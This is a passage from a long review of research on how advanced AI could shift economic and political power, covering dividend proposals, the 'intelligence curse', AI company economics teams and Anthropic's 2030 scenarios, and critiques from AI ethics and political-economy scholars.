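Taxes could recover some of this from people who don't need it, but the gross cost would still be huge. For 1% of AI companies' income to pay everyone $1,000, the companies would have to earn $830 trillion a year, about seven times what the world now produces. The reader also expected prices to collapse. If everything became ten times cheaper, $100 would buy what $1,000 buys now, and the companies would need to earn only $83 trillion. But poor households spend much of their money on food and housing, which depend on land and energy as well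 as labour, so those prices may fall much less.

Both sides could therefore be right, about different economies. Yelizarova expects modest payments to buy a lot once AI has made goods cheap. The dangerous period comes before that, when many people have lost their wages and the new wealth has not yet arrived. Her suggestion to start with the poorest makes more sense for those years. Paying $1,000 each to the poorest tenth of humanity would cost about $830 billion, or 0.7% of world output.

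Yelizarova finds a weakness in every method of collecting the money. Under the "Windfall Clause", an earlier proposal, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, but they could hide or reinvest those profits. Owning shares would give the public a firmer legal claim, but it would have to buy them before anyone knows which companies will succeed. A charge on employers that automate would work only if AI companies agreed to stop serving those that refused to pay, and taxes would require international agreement.

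She expects a crisis to force governments to act, as industrial poverty led to public schools and pensions and the Second World War led to the World Bank. These precedents may not hold, because those governments needed healthy workers and willing soldiers, and a government with advanced AI might not. For the same reason, it matters whether the law protects a dividend, since people gain very little power from an income that a government can stop at will. Alaska can reduce its dividend in a budget crisis, whereas tribal law protects the Cherokee payments.

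Yelizarova's essay is part of the AGI Social Contract, an anthology the Trust publishes through the newsletter that Deric Cheng runs. One of the anthology's starting points is the loss of wage taxes, which Korinek and Lockwood also address. Income and payroll taxes supply 84% of US federal revenue, while corporate taxes supply only 9%. Contributors planned to write about topics including a new global minimum tax on companies, help for displaced workers modelled on a US programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade, and limited legal rights for AI agents, similar to those of corporations.

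The opening essay described a "centuries-old" bargain in which people exchange work for income and security. A reader objected that slavery was legal in the United States until the 1860s, and the essay's author agreed that the real history was much uglier. Enslaved people's work was extremely valuable, yet it won them no rights. So being economically necessary may help people secure good treatment, but it isn't enough.

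### Keeping people economically useful

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine support redistribution but don't trust it to last, because they think a government that earns its income from AI has little reason to keep paying. In The Intelligence Curse, they propose a sequence of remedies under the headings "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize".

Drago and Laine begin with catastrophes because they think fear of one is the most likely reason for governments to centralise AI. After an engineered pandemic, for example, voters might accept a single national AI project with control over most of the economy. They would rather remove the danger with technology, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They want governments to fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American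 programme that accelerated Covid vaccines.

Drago and Laine argue that if AI is safe enough to spread widely, the next step is to build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. A small manufacturer might adapt a robot model with data from its own workshop and keep that data away from the large AI companies. This draws on Friedrich Hayek's argument that an economy depends on local knowledge that no central planner can collect. Drago and Laine accept that the advantages of local knowledge will eventually fade, but hope that by then many people will own part of the AI economy. Each person might have AI agents trained in detail on their judgement, and the agents' earnings would count as that person's income. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, which conflicts with the legal rights for AI agents that the AGI Social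 Contract planned to consider.

The plan depends on how long people remain useful. When Drago and Laine wrote, the trend suggested that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. METR, the evaluator whose figures they used, has since reported that AI can complete tasks of up to 27 hours, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, in less than a year AI would be able to complete tasks that take people a month of working hours. METR's measure requires success only half the time, so 80% reliability would take longer, but probably much less than seven years. People may remain useful for longer at vague tasks that depend on context, as Drago and Laine expected.

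Drago and Laine tried to put the plan into practice by founding Workshop Labs, a company that aimed to help people pass on their skills to private AI models under their own control. Built In's *Workshop Labs* lists five employees. The company has since joined Thinking Machines, an AI developer started by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and both founders now work there. The Intelligence Curse presents the move as continuing the same mission. That may be right, since Thinking Machines' first product was a service for customising open models, but a plan to spread AI across many small owners now depends partly on one well-funded company. Drago and Laine also mentor newcomers through MATS, where their subjects include structural risk.

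### Would the remedies work?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks some of Drago and Laine's proposed remedies are the wrong ones. He spent about an hour and a half on *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), where he says he worries more about misaligned AI than about either of these problems. He mainly objects that companies already have enormous incentives to make workers more productive with AI. Extra effort would add little and might speed up AI itself, so it might not extend the period in which people remain useful. He also doubts that local or open-source AI can keep up with the largest companies.

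Greenblatt would put more effort into giving each person an AI representative that is loyal to them and as capable as anyone else's. It could invest their savings well and warn them if, for example, a company was escaping its shareholders' control. To make this possible, he would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, with safeguards against uses such as bioweapons. Many firms could then compete to offer the most loyal version, much as telephone companies compete while sharing a network that one of them owns. His third priority is public awareness, so that people bargain while they still have power.

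Laine agreed with most of this. He thought the retraining rule was a great idea, and he and Drago had already proposed AI aligned to individual users, as Greenblatt acknowledged. Laine disagreed about how much the direction of technology can change. He thinks the race to build independent AI agents is about half due to culture, and that computers would be much harder to use today if Steve Jobs had never lived. He also argued that tools that make people more productive could leave them with more power when the fastest changes begin. He asked Greenblatt about Hayek's point, but Greenblatt had decided not to spend more time on the discussion.

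METR's figures support Greenblatt's view on the value of buying time, though they don't show that AI companies couldn't have chosen differently. Other commenters pointed out a serious gap in his own proposal. An adviser good enough to protect an ordinary person from a government's lawyers may not exist until AI can already replace that person. One commenter asked what a representative could bargain with on behalf of a labourer whom robots had completely outclassed. Another expected a citizen with one weak model to lose an argument with a government running tens of thousands of stronger ones.

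A third commenter replied that "the powers that be" are many competing groups, some of which would want to protect ordinary people. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Good advice is most useful to people who still have savings, a job or a vote that counts. People without savings may need a share of AI income first, although Greenblatt considers redistribution a lower priority for now.

### Making decisions together

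Several organisations aim to help large groups of people work out what they want and get governments or companies to listen. The AI Objectives Institute built Talk to the City, software that uses language models to sort thousands of comments into themes. Drago and Laine consider it an early example of tools that would let a politician ask an AI about voters' views on any question and get an answer as rich as if Alexis de Tocqueville had spent a year travelling among them.

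The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit founded by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, has tried giving the public a say in how an AI model behaves. In 2023, it worked with Anthropic to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Roughly half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules but was not obliged to use them in its products.

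Consultation in general has the same limitation. It helps a government that wants to serve its citizens, but it gives other governments no new reason to listen to theirs. Consultation tools may still be worth building now, because officials are more likely to adopt a tool that has already worked elsewhere, as Laine argued to Greenblatt.

Metaculus collects forecasts from thousands of volunteers and scores them once the answer is known. Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and previously led the AI Objectives Institute, has been its chief executive since 2024. In one of its best-known questions, volunteers forecast when the first general AI system will appear. People can infer little from that date about who will hold power afterwards, but they could use the same method to forecast labour's share of income or the share of company decisions that AI makes. Such forecasts would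 give people earlier warning of lost influence, if researchers could agree on what to measure.

### Adapting the state

Samuel Hammond is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that works on technology and government. He has argued since 2023 that AI will change society faster than public agencies can respond. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists his May 2026 talk as "Post-AGI Statecraft".

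Hammond wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) with Justin Bullock and Seb Krier. They apply the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government might use it to watch and control everyone, or private groups might become so capable that the government could no longer enforce its laws or keep the public's trust.

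Fixing one of these two failures can worsen the other. Giving officials better AI helps a weak state keep up, but it also gives a would-be despot better tools, so much depends on which part of the state improves first. Drago and Laine want faster courts and legislatures because a president with AI could act many times before a judge had heard the first case.

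## Which teams inside AI companies study effects on society?

Several AI companies now employ economists and social scientists to study company records and think about what comes next. Those records show much about how quickly AI is spreading through workplaces, which outside researchers have to estimate. Anthropic published several large studies in 2026. OpenAI also has an economics team, though at least two researchers reportedly left amid complaints about what it could publish. Google DeepMind's researchers have written more about how AI agents might trade and bargain with one another.

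| Company | Team | Subject | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Economic Research | Jobs, growth and productivity | Records of Claude use, surveys, data on Anthropic's own staff |
| Anthropic | Societal Impacts | How Claude affects people's thinking, work and relationships | Conversations and interviews |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team | The limits of what AI can do, especially in cybersecurity | Tests of AI systems |
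| OpenAI | Economic Research | How people use ChatGPT and how it changes work | Records of ChatGPT use, projects with outside economists |
| Google DeepMind | Researchers on AGI policy and safety | Economies of AI agents | Mostly theory |

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic's three teams have been part of the Anthropic Institute since March 2026. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads it as Head of Public Benefit. The Verge reported that it started with about 30 people. Anthropic says the Institute will share publicly what the company learns from building its most advanced systems, and will listen to workers and communities that AI may displace. A separate Public Policy team argues for the company's positions on matters such as export controls. This separation should make it easier for the Institute to publish inconvenient results, although both answer to the same company.

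Three of the first hires show what the Institute wants to add. Anton Korinek took leave from the University of Virginia to join the economists. Matt Botvinick, a former senior director of research at Google DeepMind, leads work on AI and the rule of law. That work is close to the Institute for Law & AI's concern about government AI agents that follow illegal orders. Zoë Hitzig was hired to connect the economists' work to the training of Claude.

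Hitzig had recently resigned from OpenAI. According to Tech Brew (2026), she objected to advertising in ChatGPT because users had confided in it to an unprecedented degree. OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's replies, but she expected the company to gradually weaken that promise because it needed revenue. This is a structural argument because it does not require bad intentions. It could apply to any developer that depends on income from its users, including her new employer.

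The Institute collects a great deal of data. One study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, covered about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) used an AI interviewer to question Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. Those users chose to take part, so they may not represent Claude's customers, let alone the public. Anthropic's *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026) reports a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, which is better evidence of public opinion. In that survey, 64% feared that AI would cause job losses and 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for thinking.

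### Three scenarios for 2030

In their scenarios for transformative AI, Korinek and colleagues treat each job as a set of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* illustrates this with a nurse, who checks on patients, draws blood, records vital signs and orders supplies. AI can't bathe a patient, but it might help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation, or order the supplies on its own, which they call automation. New tasks may also appear, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients need care most urgently.

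People perform each task millions of times, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, so the effect of AI depends on how widely people use it as well as on what it can do. In the substantial scenario, AI can do 30% of the economy's tasks and people use it for 40% of those, so it affects 12% of tasks.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
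| Productivity gain on those tasks | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that is automation | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Growth in output over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
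| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

A rough calculation explains the growth figures. Korinek and colleagues express productivity gains as logarithms, so a 57% gain becomes 0.45. Labour earns 60% of income, so productivity across the economy rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3%. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, and the extra machines and buildings account for most of the remaining five percentage points of output growth.

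In the model, unemployment comes from the difficulty of changing jobs. About 62% of American workers are in occupations classed as cognitive, including management, sales and office work. When AI reduces demand for these workers, their wages fall too slowly for employers to keep everyone, so some lose their jobs. They then have to compete for the remaining office jobs or retrain, for example as electricians. In normal times, about one in seven people who find work after being unemployed switch between cognitive and other occupations. The extreme scenario assumes that searching for work in the other group is only about a quarter as effective as normal. AI hasn't yet displaced enough people for anyone to estimate that figure well, so the 11.9% unemployment rate is only as reliable as this guess and several others.

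Builders and electricians do well in the extreme scenario because AI makes their labour comparatively scarce. But the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. If robots improved quickly, the 34% gain for manual workers might be smaller or not last. The model also leaves out the further layoffs that could follow when laid-off workers spend less.

Several of the economists who reviewed a draft raised objections that Anthropic says are still open. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model does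 not include that process, and Korinek and colleagues instead assume that AI becomes more productive each year.

They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and current statistics can't distinguish between them because the scenarios diverge mostly after 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on. Much depends on how quickly people adopt AI. Clark told NPR that AI would get "really, really good" but would enter the economy more slowly than that improvement suggests, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

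This uncertainty explains an apparent disagreement at Anthropic. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, published an essay arguing that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. Fortune (2026) saw a sharp tension between the essay and repeated warnings from Dario Amodei, the chief executive, about the loss of white-collar jobs. Both could be right, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was predicting the future.

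### What staff and the public expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) examines where disagreements about AI's future come from. In August 2026, the survey company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 American adults through an online panel, and Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees. The researchers, who included Korinek, Charles I. Jones and McCrory, ran the responses through the scenario model to work out what growth those answers implied.

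| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work | 5% | Over half |
| US growth implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The public's median answer matches the growth rate in the substantial scenario. The median employee's answers imply faster growth than the extreme scenario, which some reviewing economists considered too far-fetched to count as a scenario. The public is also more deeply divided than its median suggests, since 40% of adults said AI would never make a Nobel-level discovery and about as many expected one by 2030.

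Staff and the public agreed much more about consequences. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was almost equally strong. According to Junghwan Park's Korean summary of the study (2026), the researchers conclude that the two groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market. Reported time savings support this. Among people who use AI in their jobs, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public.

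Experience is probably only part of the explanation. People who doubt that AI will advance quickly are less likely to join Anthropic, and a single survey can't separate what employees have learned there from what they already believed. The surveys' different answer options could also affect the comparison. The public could answer "not sure", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question, while staff could only skip questions. When Morning Consult repeated the public survey in September with 7,613 adults, the implied growth rate was 5.6%, so the public's figure at least seems stable.

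The study does not examine the political implications of this gap. Ryan Greenblatt wants people to bargain over AI while they still have power, but they are less likely to do so if they expect AI to take over about a quarter of their work rather than most of it. Meanwhile, the people who expect more dramatic change are building the technology.

### Anthropic as its own test case

Anthropic published a study of its own workforce on the same day as the expectations study. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools, and the company filled a smaller share of its technical jobs with junior people. Hiring managers emphasized judgement and the ability to work independently more, and technical expertise less.

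The result most relevant to gradual disempowerment is that even Anthropic employees outside technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They have responded by building tools that summarise and monitor the agents' work. This is a reasonable way to cope, but it means that people increasingly see the work through software, without anyone having to give up control deliberately. Researchers who want to measure lost influence could ask other companies what share of their AI output no human reads, and whether it is growing.

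Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The researchers looked outside Anthropic because it is an unusual employer, whose staff build the tools they use and believe in them. The companies often got the most value from AI by reorganising roles around it, and they reported less hiring but few layoffs. This could help explain why McCrory had found no clear rise in unemployment, since a company that stops recruiting graduates changes who gets a start in the profession without dismissing anyone. But the interviews cover only Claude's customers, and can't show how many jobs the economy as a whole has lost or gained.

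### Can Anthropic steer AI towards helping workers?

Drago and Laine's plan depends on developers choosing to build AI that assists workers. Anthropic's ability to steer Claude that way matters more than whether its economists want to, and the evidence suggests Anthropic has some influence, but not much.

Anthropic's usage records show that automation depends partly on the product. About half of use on the Claude website looks like automation, in which the user hands over a task and Claude does it. The share is about three quarters among businesses that build Claude into their own software. Anthropic can design its website to involve users' judgement more often, but it has less control over what businesses build. A business that wants to automate a call centre could buy another company's AI if Claude made this difficult.

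McCrory discussed a different remedy with the economist Jason Furman at Harvard in September 2026. According to Zhao Ying of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, McCrory proposed considering a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI systems process and developers charge for. He compared this to taxes on carbon or tobacco, as a way to discourage excessive use of AI. Like Korinek and Lockwood, he also suggested taxing consumption if labour's share of income falls.

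A token tax would make AI more expensive compared with human labour, so some employers would automate less or later. But it wouldn't by itself steer them towards AI that helps workers. A program that assists a nurse and one that replaces the nurse could use the same number of tokens and be taxed the same amount. A government that wanted to favour the first would have to tell the two apart, which is hard because the same tool often helps one worker and lets an employer do without another.

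McCrory thought current data looked more like AI adding to skilled people's work than replacing it. But he also said the heaviest adopters were well-paid, highly skilled people, and he expected inequality to grow. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) says AI could become a general substitute for human labour and calls sharing the gains the central challenge. This puts more of the burden on governments than on the design of Claude.

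### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI's economics team grew out of its AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, which also studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI disbanded that team when Brundage left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that its economists then moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, so work on jobs continued, but no longer alongside the readiness research.

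OpenAI's best-known economic study is probably *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). It estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks for about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks for about 19%. Korinek and colleagues used later ratings from the same line of research to set how much work AI could do in their scenarios. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) used the company's records and found that most messages were unrelated to paid work. Two of its seven authors, Hitzig and Tom Cunningham, have since left OpenAI.

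Cunningham left in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other team member had also left. OpenAI was accused of having become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms and of preferring favourable ones. Around the same time, as Gizmodo noted, the team announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

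OpenAI answered that it had widened its economic research since hiring Chatterji. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a message that the company should still discuss hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it has to build solutions as well as publish research on problems. That is a fair description of a company's responsibilities, but it doesn't answer the complaint. A company has to find out which jobs are disappearing before it can start building a solution to job losses, and outsiders can help only if they see the findings too.

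The eWeek and Gizmodo articles rely on a single WIRED investigation, which drew on unnamed sources and Cunningham's internal message, so they don't independently confirm it. None of this reporting identifies a finished study suppressed by OpenAI that others could now examine. But a researcher leaving a well-paid job and giving this reason is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint. Cunningham went to METR and later commented on a draft of Anthropic's scenarios.

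OpenAI has continued to bring in people from universities. It lists Annie Liang of Northwestern University and Avinash Collis as part-time "Economists in Residence" who lead their own research, and it also works with graduate students. Economists with university posts can disagree with the company more easily, but they still need its permission to use private records.

Mrinank Sharma, who helped lead the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude, also voiced concerns when he resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, writing of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". His complaint is vaguer than Cunningham's and doesn't accuse Anthropic of blocking research.

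### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, has proposed a more hopeful future than the researchers who study disempowerment expect. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), which the nonprofit Cosmos Institute published, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who affect one another can often agree on an efficient arrangement if bargaining is easy. In practice bargaining is usually too difficult, so governments set general rules instead.

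Suppose an airline wants to add a night flight over a town of 10,000 people, each of whom would accept $2 for the disturbance. If the flight is worth $30,000 to the airline, it could pay everyone and still gain $10,000. If the flight is worth only $10,000, it should not take off. Asking all 10,000 people is impractical, so the town either bans all night flights or allows them all. Krier expects AI agents to conduct such negotiations almost for free, based on their owners' preferences. People could then settle many conflicts directly, and a central authority would have fewer reasons to decide for them.

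The idea is a useful reply to anyone who thinks advanced AI must lead to central control, but it depends heavily on who starts with which rights. The airline has to pay the residents if they have a right to quiet, but if it has a right to fly, they have to pay it to stop, and people who have lost their wages may not be able to. Bargaining works best for people who own something others want, and gradual disempowerment is a theory about how most people could lose that.

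McCrory said at Harvard that when AI systems negotiated in Anthropic's research, the more capable ones consistently got better terms from the weaker ones, and the people they represented didn't notice the imbalance. This suggests that Krier's town would get a fair price only if its agents were about as good as the airline's. Greenblatt's proposal to give each person an AI representative as capable as anyone else's would help, but somebody would have to pay for it.

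*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, warns that AI agents may form their own economy, closely connected to the human one, and that better agents could increase inequality. It suggests auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, so that influence depends less on wealth. Google DeepMind also advertised in 2025 for a researcher to study what comes after AGI, and its co-founder Shane Legg later looked for an economist to lead a small team on the subject.

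Microsoft researchers have mainly studied how AI affects particular occupations. In 2025 they analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant and found that its abilities overlapped most with the work of interpreters, writers and salespeople. This work resembles Anthropic's usage research more than Anthropic's scenarios. Meta had a Responsible AI team that worked on problems such as unfair treatment by algorithms. In 2023 it split up the team and moved most of its members to generative AI products, which shows how easily a company can redirect such a group when priorities change.

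### What insiders can and can't see

Researchers inside AI companies can study user conversations that outsiders aren't allowed to read. For its Economic Index, Anthropic regularly measures what people use Claude for, and its June 2026 report tracked use by the hour. These records show what people did, whereas a national survey relies on their memory of how they used AI. Anthropic has released some data to outside researchers and pays for some of their work, but it decides which records they can see.

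Researchers inside a company can also influence its products. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the team's findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour and to new tests. An outside critic who finds that a chatbot encourages dependence can only publish the result and hope the developer acts on it, whereas an inside researcher can ask the colleagues who train the chatbot to fix it. Those colleagues may still refuse if users prefer the chatbot as it is.

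Anthropic's usage records don't cover ChatGPT, and a conversation seldom reveals whether the user's employer later cut a job. Korinek and colleagues accept that Claude's records are only a rough guide to how people use AI in general. They also leave politics out of their scenarios, so the model can show labour's share of income falling by a quarter but not how that would affect elections or taxes.

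None of the company studies described here measures whether citizens are losing influence over the state, or how much power AI companies are gaining. Botvinick's work on the rule of law may come closer to these subjects. A company that supplies governments could begin by counting the public decisions that now pass through its AI, then ask the agencies whether they still employ enough people to make those decisions without it.

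## Which AI ethics and political-economy scholars study the same shifts in power?

Many scholars outside AI companies study how much power those companies are gaining, which researchers inside them hardly measure. Most of these scholars work in sociotechnical AI ethics, which treats AI harms as products of technology together with institutions, labour, law and inequality. Others are economists. Few of them use the phrase "gradual disempowerment". In their accounts, employers, companies and governments use AI to gain power, and AI seldom takes power for itself. Much of the evidence concerns things that have already happened.

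### Who owns the computers?

*Artificial Power*, published in June 2025 by the AI Now Institute, a New York policy organisation, is the fullest statement of the case against AI companies. AI Now begins its explanation in about 2012, when researchers found that existing algorithms worked much better with more data and computing power. Google, Microsoft and a few other companies already had both, and they hired the people who knew how to use them. Since then most researchers have pursued larger models, which benefits the companies that can afford them, while newcomers have to rent computing power. Amazon and Google, for example, back Anthropic, which spends heavily on their cloud services, so both earn money from a company that competes with their own models.

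AI Now observed that the leading developers in 2025 were much the same as two years earlier. But the OECD, which advises mostly rich countries on economic policy, finds that competition has been fairly lively over the past three years in foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products. It sees lasting risks in other parts of the industry. In September 2025 an American judge, Amit Mehta, declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with its search engine. AI Now's argument is therefore probably stronger for chips and data centres than for models.

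This distinction matters to governments that want their own AI industry. Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute argued in June 2026 that Europe's AI market is so entangled with dominant American firms that boosting supply and demand won't separate them. If a subsidised start-up in Paris rents computers from an American firm, part of the subsidy goes to that firm.

AI Now is equally concerned with the people subject to automated systems, and says AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". A bank or immigration agency that adopts such a system gains power over people who often can't see how it works or appeal its decisions. AI Now stresses that this happens whether or not the technology works well. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good example, although it relied on a crude calculation rather than AI that could do officials' work. The government estimated welfare recipients'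 fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed money unless they could prove otherwise. The method was unlawful, and it took years to stop.

The disempowerment literature has little evidence like this, with named agencies and identifiable victims. But a collection of failures can't show what AI usually does, so it doesn't support AI Now's claim that organisations consistently use AI in ways that make ordinary people's lives worse. AI Now also called the industry a bubble without a consistent source of revenue. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have since grown enormously, which weakens that claim but makes concentrated power more worrying.

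AI Now regards talk of AGI largely as a story that helps companies by making their plans seem inevitable and regulation seem like a way to lose a race. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, gave the recent example of President Trump telling the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever won it would simply win. Sinha also complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public debate that month. In November 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, distinguished real safety problems, for which rigorous risk assessment methods already exist, from extinction claims without evidence. However, showing that companies gain from talk of AGI doesn't show that AGI is far away, because they can also gain from a forecast that turns out to be right.

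### Corporate control of research

Meredith Whittaker co-founded AI Now and runs the messaging service Signal. In "The Steep Cost of Capture" (2021), she argued that university researchers need data, computing power or money from technology companies to work on leading models, and so are less free to criticise those companies. She compared the companies' influence with the American military's influence over science during the Cold War.

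Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson later measured industry's growing role in AI research in an article for Science. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Long before AI does any of the research, this shift could reduce society's ability to notice problems.

Whittaker has since turned to AI agents. At the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, she pointed out that an agent that books concert tickets and invites the user's friends needs access to a browser, a credit card, a calendar and private messages, and would probably send that information to a company's servers. This is a problem for Ryan Greenblatt's plan to give everyone a loyal AI representative. A representative can protect its user better if it has more information about them, but the company that runs it may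 get the same information. Besides asking whether the AI is loyal, which is Greenblatt's main concern, Whittaker would ask who owns the computer it runs on.

### The people who do the work

Disempowerment researchers ask what will happen when AI no longer needs human labour, while the DAIR Institute studies the labour it relies on now. Timnit Gebru founded the institute in 2021 after leaving Google in a dispute over a critical paper. "The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence", a 2022 essay by Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Gebru, describes how people in countries such as Kenya label images and remove violent material for low pay, often through subcontractors. This arrangement separates workers from one another and from the company that uses their work, so they have little chance to bargain.

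In 2023, 184 former Facebook moderators in Nairobi sued Meta and its contractors. They said they had lost their jobs for trying to organise, and that the company taking over the work refused to hire them. Their work was necessary, but they never had the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose, because a company could replace them with other people.

Miceli leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers study their own workplaces and publish their findings. They can report things that company records and economic models leave out, such as threats from a supervisor. But people who volunteer to investigate their employer may have had worse experiences than their colleagues.

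Data & Society, a research institute in New York, has studied how software takes over the management of people. Alex Rosenblat, then one of its researchers, and Luke Stark spent nine months studying Uber drivers for a 2016 paper. Uber called the drivers independent, but its app set fares, hid the destination until a driver accepted a trip, and used passengers' ratings to help decide who could keep driving. The company could see what every driver in a city was doing, while each driver knew little beyond the next trip. In 2024, Aiha Nguyen and Alexandra Mateescu of Data & Society also studied how employers use generative AI to change the value of people's work.

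Rosenblat and Stark describe Uber drivers who had no manager to persuade, even when they had a good excuse. This resembles the argument about coups on a much smaller scale. A supervisor can overlook a late arrival, just as a soldier can refuse an order, and automation removes the person who might have done so. Rosenblat and Stark showed this without relying on a forecast about AI, and in their account the power always belongs to Uber.

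### Who chooses what technology does?

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, MIT economists who shared the 2024 Nobel prize with James Robinson, ask why companies so often build technology that controls or replaces workers. In Power and Progress (2023), they argue that people who already hold power choose the direction technology takes, and often persuade everyone else that there is no alternative.

In *Power and Progress*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson mainly dispute the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". For wages to rise, a new technology has to make an extra worker more valuable to employers, usually by creating new tasks. Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

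The cotton gin, a 1790s machine for cleaning cotton, met only one of these conditions. It made enslaved people's labour in the American South far more profitable, and planters responded by expanding slavery. In Britain, textile machines raised output for decades while most workers' wages barely moved. Wages grew steadily only later in the nineteenth century, when railways and new industries created more kinds of work and workers won the right to vote and to organise.

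In this account, power includes the ability to persuade. Ferdinand de Lesseps had built the Suez Canal without locks, and his fame helped him convince investors that the same design would work in Panama. More than 20,000 people died there before his company collapsed. Jedlička similarly uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door. People decide whether to walk through it, and those who want to go through can pay others to open it.

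Acemoglu and Johnson agree with disempowerment researchers that workers' bargaining power determines who benefits, but they see far more room for choice. They want governments to stop taxing labour more heavily than machines, break up the largest technology companies and pay for research into tools that help workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards replacing people, even if most would prefer otherwise.

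Acemoglu and Johnson draw on a thousand years of history, far more than the safety literature does. But all their cases come from economies that still needed workers, so the recovery of British wages may be a poor guide to an economy that doesn't. Acemoglu expects AI to have a small effect on growth, so he worries less than Kulveit about such an economy.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, cite *Power and Progress* on the downsides they expect from AI, such as the inequality that earlier technologies brought to capitalist societies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, but argue that the change will take decades. They also reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

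In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages and finds something that slows each one.

| Stage | Example from programming | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same methods |
| Products | AI code editors | Models are more capable than they are reliable |
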